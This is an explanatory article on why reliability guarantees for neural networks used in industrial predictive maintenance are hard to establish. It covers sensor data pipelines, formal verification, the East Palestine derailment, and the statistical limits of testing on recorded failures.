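# Why reliability guarantees for neural networks in industrial predictive maintenance are hard to obtain

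## How neural networks predict machine failures from sensor data

Predictive maintenance means servicing a machine when data on its condition suggest that it will soon fail, instead of on a fixed schedule or after it breaks. Factories, airlines and utilities fit sensors to pumps, engines and gearboxes, and software turns the readings into a warning or an estimate of the time left before failure. In much recent research that software is a neural network, a mathematical function with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers that a computer tunes on past examples. Whether anyone can guarantee that the network will warn in time depends a good deal on its inputs and what it computes from them.

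### Maintenance strategies and how common they are

Reactive maintenance means repairing a machine after it breaks. Preventive maintenance follows a schedule based on time or usage. *Research Suggests Significant Benefits to Investing in Advanced Machinery Maintenance*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compares it to changing a car's oil after 3 months or 3,000 miles. Such a schedule replaces some parts long before they wear out and comes too late for parts that wear unusually fast. Predictive maintenance is meant to avoid both errors by using measurements to decide when to act, much as newer cars track several variables and indicate when the oil needs changing. NIST treats the term as analogous to "condition-based maintenance" and gives temperature, noise and vibration as typical data.

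Engineers practised condition-based maintenance for decades before they applied AI to it, according to *AI in manufacturing*, a chapter of the OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). AI lets them detect more complex failure patterns in larger streams of data. Because sensors and computing cost money, the approach suits a steel rolling mill that runs around the clock better than spinning equipment in a textile plant, where repair after a breakdown may be cheaper.

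"Industry 4.0" means manufacturing in which machines, sensors and software exchange data over a network and use that data to control production. The "Internet of Things" is the network of connected devices, which companies can monitor and control over the internet.

Available statistics only indirectly measure how widely neural networks are used to predict machine failures. Eurostat's *Use of Internet of Things in enterprises* reports that 29% of EU enterprises used Internet of Things devices in 2021, and that 24% of those used them for condition-based maintenance. Multiplying these shares gives about 7% of all enterprises with ten or more workers, and the equivalent figure for those with 250 or more is about 21%. These figures cover sensors regardless of how their readings are analysed. The OECD reports that 2.8% of EU manufacturers used AI to optimise production processes in 2024, a category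 that includes predictive maintenance, quality control, drones and robots. Petroleum refiners had the highest share, at 10.7%. Fraunhofer ISI's *Artificial Intelligence in Production*, based on a survey of German industry, reports that about 16% of firms used AI in production for any purpose.

In NIST's *Machinery Maintenance Survey*, US establishments attributed on average 45.7% of their maintenance and repair costs to reactive maintenance, 31.8% to preventive and 17.3% to predictive. The survey counted any use of condition data as predictive, so maintenance based on readings from a handheld vibration meter would count. None of these surveys reports neural network use separately.

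### From a vibration sensor to a work order

A pump, for example, might have a vibration sensor (an accelerometer) on the housing of one bearing. *Advancing machine fault diagnosis* (Vashishtha, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025) calls vibration analysis the most widely used monitoring technique, but notes that the signal picks up interference on its way through the machine, that the technique works poorly at the low frequencies of slow machinery, and that some housings are too hot or too enclosed for a sensor.

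Electronics convert the vibration into numbers at a fixed rate. To capture a component that vibrates 2,000 times a second, they must take more than 4,000 readings a second. Engineers therefore start from the components' natural frequencies and decide how many multiples of them to capture. Vashishtha and colleagues note that there is no standard yet for collecting such data for machine learning.

The sensors send their readings to a gateway, a small computer near the machine that collects data from many sensors, timestamps them and forwards them to a server. Raw vibration data are bulky, so a gateway may condense each burst of readings into a few figures, such as the root mean square (the square root of the average squared reading). For example, it might send a root mean square of 2.0 at 10:52 and 3.0 at 11:12.

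El-Ghoussani, De Vita and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Series Foundation Model Embeddings for Remaining Useful Life Estimation*, describe the next steps for sensor data from two types of Nokia device. Network delays and unsynchronised hardware made the readings irregular, while most pretrained models need regular intervals. They therefore drew a straight line between neighbouring readings and took its value at each full hour. For the pump, 11:00 falls 8 minutes into a 20-minute gap, so the value is 2.0 + 1.0 × 8/20 = 2.4, which no sensor measured. Where the gap between two readings exceeded a set limit, they discarded the interval.

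They removed entries without a valid number, then clipped the rest by replacing values above the 99th percentile of the training data with the 99th percentile, and values below the 1st percentile with the 1st. Then they scaled each channel so that its training data had mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the pump's training data have a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.4, the reading of 2.4 becomes 1.0. Clipping protects the network from absurd values, but it also removes differences between extreme readings. If the 99th percentile is 3.1, readings of 4 and 40 both become 3.1, so the network receives the same input for both, whether a failing bearing or a faulty sensor produced them.

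The network receives a window, which is a block of recent readings from several sensors over several time steps. For the first Nokia device, a window held 87 channels over 5 hourly steps, or 435 numbers. The researchers also tried longer windows; a window of 80 steps holds 6,960 numbers. Every hour, the window moves forward one step and the network computes a new output.

Suppose the network predicts that the pump has 12 days of life left. Because the prediction is below a threshold the maintenance department chose, say 14 days, ordinary software opens a work order that names the machine, the task and the deadline. A planner then has to find a technician, the spare bearing and an hour when the pump can stop.

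On real equipment, the best model from El-Ghoussani and colleagues was off by an average of 44 days for one device type and 64 days for the other when it used 5-step windows, on a scale capped at 1,000 days. Both errors are more than three times as long as a 14-day threshold. However, these averages combine devices close to failure with devices years away from it, so they do not show how large the error is in the last two weeks before failure, when the work order depends on it.

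### Three tasks and their outputs

A neural network used for predictive maintenance may detect anomalies, diagnose faults or predict remaining useful life (RUL), the time or number of operating cycles left before a component fails or must be replaced. The OECD treats these as separate tasks.

Anomaly detection checks whether a machine is behaving normally. It produces a score, which becomes a yes or no once someone sets a threshold. Developers can train such a system largely on data from healthy machines, which is plentiful. An alarm does not identify the fault, and an unusual reading may have a harmless cause, such as a change in the industrial process.

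Fault diagnosis assigns a window of sensor data to one of a list of fault types. For rotating machinery, the list might contain imbalance, misalignment, lubrication failure and bearing defects, which leave slightly different signatures in the vibration. The network typically outputs a score for each type, and the type with the highest score is the diagnosis. Developers need labelled examples of every fault on the list, but some faults are rare. The network cannot correctly diagnose a fault that is not on the list.

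A network that predicts remaining useful life outputs a number of days or cycles. The natural training data are run-to-failure records, each containing the sensor history of one machine or component from the start of service until it failed. Developers label each moment in a record with the time left before failure, which involves some choices. Reliable machines rarely fail, so they produce few such records. According to the OECD, a model trained on one machine type or pattern of use may also do poorly on another unless someone adapts it.

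### What the network computes

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Pal, Manzanas Lopez and Johnson (2023), in *Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks using Star-Based Reachability Analysis*, a study of networks for batteries and turbine engines, write a layer as

v = σ(W × u + b)

Here u is the layer's list of input numbers and v is its list of output numbers. W is a table of weights, b is a list of constants called biases, and σ is an activation function. The layer computes each number in v by taking a weighted sum of the inputs, adding a bias, and applying σ to the result. A very common choice for σ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

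A toy network with two inputs shows the arithmetic. Let x₁ be the scaled vibration of the pump and x₂ its scaled temperature, and let the network compute

h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ + x₂ − 1)

h₂ = max(0, −x₁ + x₂)

remaining days = 90 − 30h₁ + 10h₂

With x₁ = 1.0 and x₂ = 0.5, h₁ is 1.5 and h₂ is 0, so the network outputs 45 days. If the vibration drops to 0.2, h₁ becomes 0, h₂ becomes 0.3, and the output rises to 93 days.

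As long as h₁ is positive and h₂ is zero, the network computes a single linear formula, 120 − 60x₁ − 30x₂. When either unit switches on or off, a different linear formula applies. A ReLU network has one such formula for each possible combination of "on" and "off" units. Two units allow at most four combinations, and n units allow up to 2ⁿ, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. Each formula is simple, but there are too many to check one at a time.

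Training sets the weights by repeatedly running the network on recorded windows of sensor data, measuring how far its outputs are from the labels, and adjusting every weight slightly to reduce the error. El-Ghoussani and colleagues trained about 300,000 weights and biases for their first device in roughly two hours on one graphics processor. No engineer chose those numbers, and no single number corresponds to a rule about failing hardware that a reviewer could inspect.

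The designs in use in 2025 and 2026 differ mainly in how they handle time:

- Convolutional networks slide one small set of weights along the window, so that they can pick up the same pattern wherever it occurs. Vashishtha and colleagues devote their review to this family, which is popular for fault diagnosis.
- Recurrent networks process the window step by step and carry a summary forward. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) is the best-known type, and *Bi-cLSTM* (2026) applies a version that runs through the window in both directions to aircraft engines.
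- Transformers compute, for each part of the window, how much weight every other part should have. *PerFormer* (2025) is an example for remaining life, and *Temporal convolutional and fusional transformer model with Bi-LSTM encoder-decoder* (2025) combines all three designs.
- Pretrained time-series models start from a large network that its developers have already trained on many other series. El-Ghoussani and colleagues left one such model, Chronos-2, unchanged and trained only a small ReLU network on top of it.

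On the first Nokia device with 5-step windows, the convolutional, recurrent and transformer networks all had average errors between 88 and 93 days, compared with 44 days for the pretrained model and 165 for the best method without a neural network. Windows of 80 steps roughly halved the pretrained model's error. But using the pretrained model makes any guarantee harder to obtain, because the function that produces the estimate then includes all of Chronos-2 as well as the small network on top, and transformers and LSTMs contain operations, such as multiplying two computed values, that are not piecewise linear.

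### NASA's simulated engines

Researchers rarely have enough data from real failures, because operators do not let machines run with known faults and following a machine from new to broken can take years. Vashishtha and colleagues describe the public data sets that researchers use instead, many of them from laboratory rigs on which bearings are damaged on purpose or overloaded until they fail. They warn that the most famous data set, from Case Western Reserve University, was not made for machine learning and can yield results that mean little.

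For remaining useful life, a standard benchmark is C-MAPSS, named after the NASA program that generated it, the Commercial Modular Aero-Propulsion System Simulation. The engines in it are simulated turbofans, the type of jet engine that powers airliners. NASA's *CMAPSS Jet Engine Simulated Data* (2025) divides them into four subsets:

| Subset | Training engines | Test engines | Operating conditions | Fault types |
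|---|---|---|---|---|
| FD001 | 100 | 100 | 1 (sea level) | 1 (high-pressure compressor) |
| FD002 | 260 | 259 | 6 | 1 (high-pressure compressor) |
| FD003 | 100 | 100 | 1 (sea level) | 2 (high-pressure compressor, fan) |
| FD004 | 248 | 249 | 6 | 2 (high-pressure compressor, fan) |

The record of one engine is a table of numbers with one row per operating cycle and 26 columns. The columns give the engine's number, the cycle, three operating settings, and the sensor readings, in that order. NASA's column list ends with "sensor measurement 26", which must be a mistake, because the first five columns leave only 21 for sensors. Ramasso, who has worked with the data, also counts 21. The readings include temperatures at the fan inlet and at the outlets of the compressors and the low-pressure turbine, as listed in RDocumentation's *train_FD001*, along with pressures and shaft speeds. A window of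 30 cycles would hold 630 sensor readings.

Every engine starts with some wear and manufacturing variation unknown to the user, and NASA added noise to the sensor values. At some point the engine develops a fault. In the training records, the fault grows until the engine fails, so counting back from the last row gives the remaining life at each earlier row. The test records stop some time before failure, and the task is to predict how many cycles remained. NASA supplies the true counts in a separate list.

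FD001, the easiest subset, has 100 training engines and therefore 100 failures, all of the same component under the same conditions. A later collection, N-CMAPSS, uses conditions from real flights, according to the PHM Society's *2021 Data Challenge* (2021), but its engines and their failures are still synthetic.

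## What a reliability guarantee would have to say

A reliability guarantee has to use "reliability" as engineers do, to mean something they can measure, rather than in the everyday sense of seldom failing.

### Reliability as a probability

The International Electrotechnical Commission publishes its vocabulary online as Electropedia. The entry *reliability (of an electric power system)* (2009) defines reliability as the probability that a system performs its required function under stated conditions for a stated time. *Reliability, &lt;measure&gt;* (2015) gives the general version, with the notation R(t₁, t₂) for an interval, or R(t) when the interval starts at zero. The conditions include the mode of operation, the stress on the item, its environment and its maintenance. Engineers usually assume that the item works at the start. Electropedia's *reliability* (2015) allows time to be measured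 in calendar time, operating cycles or distance run, as long as the unit is clear.

Suppose a company has 1,000 working pumps on 1 January, and 990 of them run through the year without failing. The company would estimate their one-year reliability at 0.99. If the risk of failure stays at 1% a year, their five-year reliability is 0.99⁵, or about 0.95. So "99% reliable" means little without a time period. The figure also may no longer apply if the company moves the pumps from clean water to slurry.

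The system that watches the pumps has a reliability of its own, and someone has to write down its required function. For the pump in the previous section, the function might be to open a work order at least 14 days before a bearing fails. A missed failure is then a failure for which the system gave no timely warning. But a system that opened a work order for every pump every day would never miss a failure, so the function also needs a limit on false alarms, which are warnings about machines that were not about to fail. A complete guarantee might read:

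*For pumps of this model, pumping clean water at 5 to 40°C, the probability is at least 0.99 that during one year the system opens a work order at least 14 days before every bearing failure and raises no more than 20 false alarms.*

A guarantee to catch every failure is harder to meet than one that applies the same probability to each failure separately. If the system catches each failure with probability 0.99, ten bearings wear out in the year and the misses are independent, the chance of catching all ten is 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90. A supplier could truthfully advertise a 99% chance of catching each failure and still fall well short of this guarantee.

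### Accuracy, robustness, calibration and safety

Each of these four properties can hold while reliability fails.

Accuracy measures how close the outputs are to the truth, usually averaged over many cases. Suppose a bearing lasts 1,000 days and a network predicts its remaining life once a day. The prediction is 4 days too low for the first 970 days and 30 days too high for the last 30. The average error is (970 × 4 + 30 × 30)/1,000, or about 4.8 days, far better than the 44 days that El-Ghoussani and colleagues achieved on real equipment. But the prediction never drops below 27 days, so a system that opens a work order when the prediction reaches 14 days would never open one.

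Robustness means that small changes in the input cause only small changes in the output. Pal and colleagues write it as

‖x′ − x‖∞ < δ ⟹ ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖∞ < ε

Here x is the original input, x′ is the same input with noise, and f is the network. The double bars with the infinity sign stand for the largest change in any single number. If every input number changes by less than δ, every output number must change by less than ε.

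The toy network from the previous section is robust in this sense at x₁ = 1.0 and x₂ = 0.5, where it outputs 45 days. Near that point, its formula is 120 − 60x₁ − 30x₂, so changing each input by less than 0.05 changes the output by less than 60 × 0.05 + 30 × 0.05 = 4.5 days. If the pump actually has 10 days left, the prediction is 35 days too high even though the network is robust. Pal and colleagues describe robustness as a quality that ensures a system's reliability, but their formula compares one output with another, not with the true remaining life.

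A network that outputs probabilities is calibrated if the event happens in 20% of the cases to which it assigns a probability of 20%, and likewise for every other probability. Suppose 10 of 1,000 machines will fail this month and the network assigns each machine a 1% probability of failure. The network is perfectly calibrated, but its predictions don't help the maintenance department decide which machines to open.

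Safety means the absence of unacceptable harm to people or their surroundings. If a second pump starts whenever the first one stops, a warning system could miss every failure without hurting anyone. But a system that misses one failure in 10,000 may be very reliable and still not safe enough if that failure releases a toxic gas.

### What a wrong output costs

Many users of predictive maintenance do not need a guarantee. If a plant uses a network only to supplement its existing inspections, an inspector may still find a fault that the network missed, and a false alarm leads to one unnecessary inspection.

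False alarms are likely to be numerous, however, because at any given time few machines are about to fail. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 machines are, and that a detector is right on 95% of the failing machines and 95% of the healthy ones. On average it gives 9.5 true alarms and misses half a failure. It also raises an alarm for 5% of the 990 healthy machines, which makes 49.5 false alarms. The share of alarms that are real is

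9.5 / (9.5 + 49.5) ≈ 16%

A detector that caught all ten failing machines would raise the share of alarms that are real only to about 17%. To make half the alarms real, the engineers would have to cut the false alarm rate from 5% of healthy machines to about 1%. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide, because a program that labelled every machine healthy would be right 99% of the time, compared with 95% for the detector.

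The calculation also assumes one decision per machine. A network that computes a new output every hour makes 720 decisions in a 30-day month. If the false alarm rate is 0.1% per decision and errors are independent, about half of all healthy machines would trigger at least one alarm that month (1 − 0.999⁷²⁰ ≈ 0.51). Errors are not independent, because consecutive decisions use mostly the same readings, so the real share would probably be lower. Even so, the error rate per decision is a poor measure of reliability over a month of use.

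The detector could still be worth having as advice. If checking a machine costs $300 and catching a failure early saves $20,000, the 59 checks cost $17,700 and the 9.5 true alarms save $190,000. The calculation changes if the plant cancels its regular inspections to save money, because nobody is then looking for the failures the detector misses. Technicians who find nothing wrong on five visits out of six may also start to delay the visits.

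Aviation has had to deal with monitoring functions that replace inspections. According to Rajamani, in *Guidance for the Certification and Continued Airworthiness of IVHM Functions for Aviation*, most health monitoring functions on aircraft today do not affect safety, so airlines could introduce them without much regard to regulation. Rajamani's main example of a function that does replace inspections is an oil debris monitor. Worn engine bearings shed metal particles into the oil, where magnetic plugs catch them, and mechanics might inspect the plugs every 100 flight hours. If a sensor continuously estimates the debris, the manufacturer may extend the interval to 500 hours, which eliminates four out of five inspections. But if the sensor fails unnoticed just after an inspection, debris can build up for 500 hours before anyone looks, instead of 100. Rajamani's test is whether such a system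 is as safe as the scheduled maintenance it replaces. SAE International's *ARP7122 Utilizing Integrated Vehicle Health Management Systems for Airworthiness Credit* (2025) similarly bases the required level of integrity on what a failure could do to the aircraft.

Railways are having the same argument about track inspection, though the dispute does not depend on neural networks. The Association of American Railroads asked to cut visual inspections from twice a week to twice a month and to add monthly runs by vehicles that automatically measure the track's geometry, such as the distance between the rails. In December 2025 the US Federal Railroad Administration (FRA, 2025) allowed a cut to one visual inspection a week, under conditions. The vehicles may find no more than 2.0 defects per 100 miles tested, and no more than 0.1 of a more serious kind. A railway that exceeds either limit must return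 to the normal inspection schedule from the next inspection week until it meets both again. The association had wanted this to apply only after two consecutive months above the limits.

These limits cover only the track conditions that the vehicles can detect, so they leave out any other hazard. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent agency that investigates US transport accidents, raised this objection in its report on a 2021 derailment in Joplin, Montana, warning that automated systems miss the variety of hazards that a person examining the track can find. Opponents of the request cited the report in a letter published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2025). The remaining weekly inspection is partly a concession to the unions, but it and the derailment reports that FRA also requires are among the few ways to learn what the vehicles miss.

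### The East Palestine derailment

On 3 February 2023 a Norfolk Southern freight train derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, after a wheel bearing overheated. Thirty-eight cars left the track, some of them carrying hazardous chemicals. Officials later blew open five tank cars of vinyl chloride and burned the contents. The NTSB found that this decision was wrong (Fortune, 2024).

The train had passed three hot bearing detectors, which measure the temperature of passing bearings from beside the track with infrared sensors. Norfolk Southern's rules required the crew to stop and inspect the train if a bearing was 170°F or more above the outside air temperature, and to remove the car from the train if it was more than 200°F above. The NTSB's investigation gives these readings for the bearing that failed:

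| Detector | Miles since the previous detector | Reading above air temperature | Required by the temperature thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sebring | – | 38°F | Nothing |
| Salem | 11 | 103°F | Nothing |
| East Palestine | 19 | 253°F | Stop and remove the car |

By the time the train reached Salem, the bearing was much worse than the detector's reading suggested. Surveillance footage showed a fire under the car as it passed through town, and NTSB investigators said the detector there had not measured the temperature accurately. The alarm at East Palestine was correct, but the train derailed while the crew was stopping it.

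The detectors compared readings with fixed thresholds and used no neural network. This makes the case easier to analyse, because anyone can check the three readings against the rule. The detectors followed the rule each time. Even a correct mathematical proof that they would always raise an alarm at 170°F would not have helped.

There is no obvious better threshold either. The railways have since agreed on a uniform limit of 170°F and a spacing of about 15 miles between detectors, according to Fortune, but the Salem reading was 67°F below that limit. A limit of 100°F would have stopped this train at Salem, but it would presumably also stop many trains with sound bearings, for the reason shown in the example of the 1,000 machines. A neural network might have reacted to the rise of 65°F in 11 miles, but its input would have included the same inaccurate reading.

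### The guarantee as an argument

A requirement is a precise statement about inputs and outputs that the network must satisfy, such as "if the vibration is above this level, the output is below 14 days." Formal verification means proving mathematically that a requirement holds for every input in a stated set, or finding an input that breaks it, called a counterexample. To get from such a proof to a machine that does not fail takes five premises:

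1. The written requirement captures what maintenance needs.
2. The network meets the requirement for every input in a stated set.
3. The inputs that the network receives in the field stay in that set.
4. The installed device computes the same function as the verified network.
5. Acting on a correct output prevents the failure.

If all five are true, the conclusion follows. Any window from the field belongs to the stated set, so the verified network's output for it meets the requirement, and the device gives the same output. Because the requirement matches what maintenance needs, the output is a timely warning whenever a failure is coming, and acting on the warning prevents the failure.

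The toy network is small enough to show this with numbers. Its output, as before, is 90 − 30h₁ + 10h₂ days, with h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ + x₂ − 1) and h₂ = max(0, −x₁ + x₂) for scaled vibration x₁ and scaled temperature x₂. The stated set contains every input with x₁ and x₂ both between −1 and 3. Whenever x₁ is at least 2.3, the output must be below 14 days so that a work order opens.

The proof takes a few lines. When x₁ is at least 2.3, h₁ is always positive. The output is then 120 − 60x₁ − 30x₂ if h₂ is zero, and 120 − 70x₁ − 20x₂ if h₂ is positive. Both formulas fall as either input rises, so the output is largest at the lowest permitted values, x₁ = 2.3 and x₂ = −1, where it is 12 days. The requirement therefore holds for infinitely many inputs, and the set is now a verified set. (At x₁ = x₂ = 3 the output is −150 days, which is absurd as a lifetime but does open the work order.)

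The pump can still fail, with or without a warning. Suppose that a bearing loses its lubricant and becomes very hot before it starts to vibrate, with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 3. This input is in the verified set, and the network outputs 60 days. That output meets the requirement because the engineers wrote it to cover only strong vibration, which is less than maintenance needed.

Suppose the pump stands outdoors and the temperature drops one night to x₂ = −2 while the vibration is at 2.3. The network outputs 42 days, and no work order opens. The proof did not cover this input because the set stopped at x₂ = −1. If the engineers extended the set to −2, this input would be a counterexample to the requirement. Enlarging the set makes it more plausible that field inputs stay inside it, but also makes the requirement harder to prove.

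To be useful, the set of inputs that a guarantee covers has to be smaller than the entire input space and larger than a few neighbourhoods around recorded windows. Pal and colleagues distinguish local properties, which must hold for specific inputs, from global ones, which must hold over the entire input space. For a window of several hundred sensor readings, most of that space consists of combinations that no machine could produce, and it is hard to say what the right output for them would be.

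The argument can also fail because of the device that runs the network. Suppose the device saves memory by storing intermediate results in a format that cannot hold values above 2. At x₁ = 2.3 and x₂ = −1, h₁ should be 2.6, but the device stores 2. It then outputs 90 − 60 = 30 days and opens no work order, although the proof about the original network is still correct.

Finally, the device may output 12 days, as it should, and open the work order, when a new bearing takes three weeks to arrive.

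At Salem, the rule applied to the detector's reading, but the railway cared about the bearing's temperature, so the first premise was false. At East Palestine, the alarm was correct but came too late for the crew to prevent the derailment, so the fifth premise was false.

If the argument for a guarantee rests on a false premise, it gives the plant no reason to expect a warning before the next failure. This does not mean that a machine will fail. Most machines are healthy most of the time, so the plant can run for years before anyone notices the mistake.

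Because reliability is a probability, the final figure also has to account for doubts about the premises. If a proof makes the second premise certain and each of the other four has a 1% chance of being false, the chance that all five are true is between 96% and 99%. It is 96% if no two of the four are ever false together, and 99% if all four are always false together. The 1% is the hard part to justify in practice, because no obvious experiment measures the probability that a requirement captures what maintenance needs. Much of that figure would be engineering judgement.

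### Estimating a failure rate from a sample

The statistical alternative is to test the system on a sample of machines and count the failures it misses. If 200 machines fail during a field trial and the system misses 4, the estimated miss rate is 2%, with a margin of error that depends on the sample size.

A field trial does not require checking the five premises one by one. If the requirement omits overheating, the device cuts off large numbers or spare parts arrive late, the resulting failures are included in the count, provided they happen during the trial and someone records them. The 2% is an average over the sample, so it does not identify which failures the system will miss. It applies to next year only if next year's machines and conditions resemble those in the trial. A rare combination of readings may not have occurred during the trial at all, whereas a proof covers every combination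 in its set.

Much of the evidence comes from recorded data, such as the data from NASA's simulated engines. Testing on recorded data costs less than a field trial but leaves out the installed device and the maintenance crew, so the fourth and fifth premises need separate support, as they do with a proof.

Formal verification can also yield only statistics about a sample. Pal and colleagues calculate the percentage of time steps in a signal at which the network's possible outputs under noise stay within allowed bounds, and suggest it as a measure of global robustness. But a score of 95% means the check failed at one time step in twenty, and even a score of 100% covers only inputs close to the recorded ones.

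Engineers can combine the two routes. In *IPC Project ForMuLA*, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency and the equipment maker Collins Aerospace examined a neural network that estimates the remaining life of bearings in airborne equipment, for use in maintenance on the ground. They used formal methods, supported by statistical techniques, to check the quality of the data, the stability and robustness of the network, and its intended behaviour. In their April 2023 report, they concluded that such checks were possible, but that the tools needed further development to handle networks with many inputs.

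## What testing on recorded failures can establish

The simplest test of a warning system is to run it on the sensor histories of machines that failed and count the failures it misses. Even if it misses none, its true miss rate could be above zero, and the fewer failures the test contained, the higher that rate could be.

### A test with no misses

Let p be the probability that the system misses a failure, and let the test contain n failures. If the failures are independent, so that missing one does not change the chance of missing another, the probability of a test with no misses is

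(1 − p)ⁿ

With 100 failures and a miss rate of 10%, this is about 1 in 38,000, so a clean result practically rules out a miss rate that high. With a miss rate of 1% it is 37%, so a clean result rules out very little. The 95% upper limit is the miss rate at which a clean result would occur only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended 3/n to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, for samples of more than 30 patients. For a warning system the exact formula gives these limits:

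| Failures in the test, none missed | 95% upper limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 30,000 | 0.010% |

An upper limit of 1 in 10,000 on the miss rate requires about 30,000 recorded failures with no misses. A single miss among 100 failures raises the limit from 3.0% to 4.7%. The field trial in the previous section had 4 misses among 200 failures, which gives an estimated miss rate of 2% and an upper limit of about 4.5%.

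A limit of 3% means that a system with a miss rate of 3% or more would pass such a test at most one time in 20. It does not mean that there is a 95% probability that the miss rate is below 3%. If 20 suppliers each submit a system that misses 3% of failures, on average one of them will get a perfect score.

The example guarantee for pumps required a 0.99 probability of catching every bearing failure in a year. For a plant with ten failures a year, the miss rate would have to be about 0.1% or lower, and showing that takes about 3,000 failures without a miss. The plant would need about 300 years to collect them. The limit on false alarms is much easier to test, because a plant with 1,000 pumps records almost 1,000 pump-years of healthy operation every year.

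### Why factories have few recorded failures

Maintenance prevents failures that would otherwise provide test data. When a technician replaces a worn bearing before it fails, the bearing's record ends early, and nobody learns whether it had 10 days left or 200. Statisticians call such a record censored. Opening the old bearing can confirm that it was damaged, but can't show when it would have failed.

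The failures that a plant does record are also a biased sample, since they are the ones its existing maintenance did not prevent. The bias grows once a network is in service, because its correct warnings lead to repairs that prevent failures, while the failures it misses stay in the record. A plant that looked only at machines that broke down could conclude that the network misses nearly every failure.

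Researchers instead use laboratory collections, which are small compared with the numbers in the table above. The four discussed later in this section have between 17 and 33 usable bearings each.

### Thousands of windows from one machine

Researchers often report thousands of test cases because they cut each recording into many windows and count every window. Suppose a test uses 100 machines that failed and takes 200 windows from each. The formula gives an upper limit of 0.015% if n is the number of windows (20,000), but 3% if n is the number of machines (100).

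The second figure is the right one for missed failures. Windows from one machine share the same bearing, mounting, sensor and background noise, and overlapping windows also share some of the same readings. If the network misses the fault in one window, it will probably miss it in the next. A missed failure also happens only once per machine, when no window leads to a warning in time.

For the error rate per window, survey statisticians have a formula that puts a rough number on the loss. If each of k machines supplies m windows, and ρ is the correlation between the errors on two windows from the same machine, the test is worth about

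km / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent windows. With k = 100, m = 200 and ρ = 0.5, that is 199 instead of 20,000. Even a correlation of 0.1 leaves only 957.

Failures on different machines can also share a cause. If a plant packs 40 bearings with grease from one contaminated drum, their failures may produce similar sensor data, and 40 correct warnings would then be closer to the evidence from one independent success than from 40.

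### Very low failure rates

Two papers from 1993 made the general argument that testing cannot establish very low failure rates for software. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, wrote at NASA about systems such as flight controls, where the requirement might be a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a 10-hour flight. If the failure rate is constant, the mean time to failure is then about 10¹⁰ hours. Testers who run n copies at once should expect to wait 10¹⁰/n hours for the first failure:

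| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

One failure is also far too few for a good estimate, so a real test would take longer still.

In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculated how likely a program is to keep running after t₀ hours without a failure. For an observer with no prior opinion of the program, the probability that it will run for another t hours without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 failure-free hours, it has an even chance of running for another 1,000, and establishing an even chance of a billion hours would take a billion hours of failure-free testing.

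If we treat every miss rate as equally likely before testing, and the system then catches 100 failures in a row, the chance that it catches the next one is 101/102, or about 99%. The chance that it catches all of the next 100 is only 101/201, or about 50%.

Repairing the system after each miss and continuing to test doesn't help much either. Littlewood and Strigini show data from one command and control program in which nearly 12 times as much testing raised the estimated time to the next failure less than fourfold, because the faults that cause frequent failures appear first. A repair can also introduce a new fault. This is a serious concern for a neural network because retraining it on a missed failure may change all of its weights, which would make the failures the old network caught weak evidence about the new one.

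Most maintenance systems do not need anything close to 10⁻⁹, and Bishop's *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* questions whether even safety-critical software does. But much more modest targets are also hard to demonstrate. A warning system, like a reactor's emergency shutdown system, has to work on the rare occasions when something else goes wrong. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines that did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 such occasions. Showing that a bearing warning system achieves that rate requires 30,000 recorded failures.

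### Prior evidence, simulation and accelerated ageing

Three common replies to this argument can each reduce the number of field failures a test needs, but each relies on an assumption.

Prior evidence is anything engineers knew before the test, such as the record of earlier versions or of similar systems. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for using all of it when a test has produced no events, such as missed failures. The paper points out that supposedly neutral starting assumptions give different results. After 100 failures without a miss, for instance, two popular ones put the chance of missing the next failure at 1.0% and 0.5%. The paper also warns that cautious upper limits can lead to poor decisions later. Suppose an old system missed 20 of 1,000 failures and a new one missed none of 100. The upper limits on their miss rates are 2.9% and 3.0%, so a plant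 that compares limits would keep the old system, although the new one is probably better.

This reply assumes that the prior evidence is relevant and that someone has judged its strength correctly. Littlewood and Strigini object that there is no accepted measure of how similar two software products are. Even if all projects were equally likely to succeed, eight successes in a row would justify only a 90% expectation that the ninth will succeed. In their example, an observer who can test for only a thousand hours, but wants to conclude that the system has an even chance of running a million hours without failure, must believe almost that much before testing begins.

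Expert confidence is also less helpful than it looks. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, expect expert judgement to remain part of dependability arguments and want its doubt treated formally. Suppose an expert is 99% sure that the miss rate is at most 1 in 10,000, and has no view about the remaining 1%. In the worst case, if the expert is wrong, the system misses every failure. The chance of missing the next failure could then be as high as 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0001, or about 1%, nearly all of it due to the expert's 1% doubt. That is about a hundred times the expert's upper limit. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, describes expensive analyses that support claims of very improbable accidents as "so often wrong", so error is not a remote possibility.

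Simulation can supply any number of failures. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their argument after two decades. They accepted that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but thought this moved the doubt to the test equipment and to the "oracle", the procedure that decides whether each output was right. They denied having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence available.

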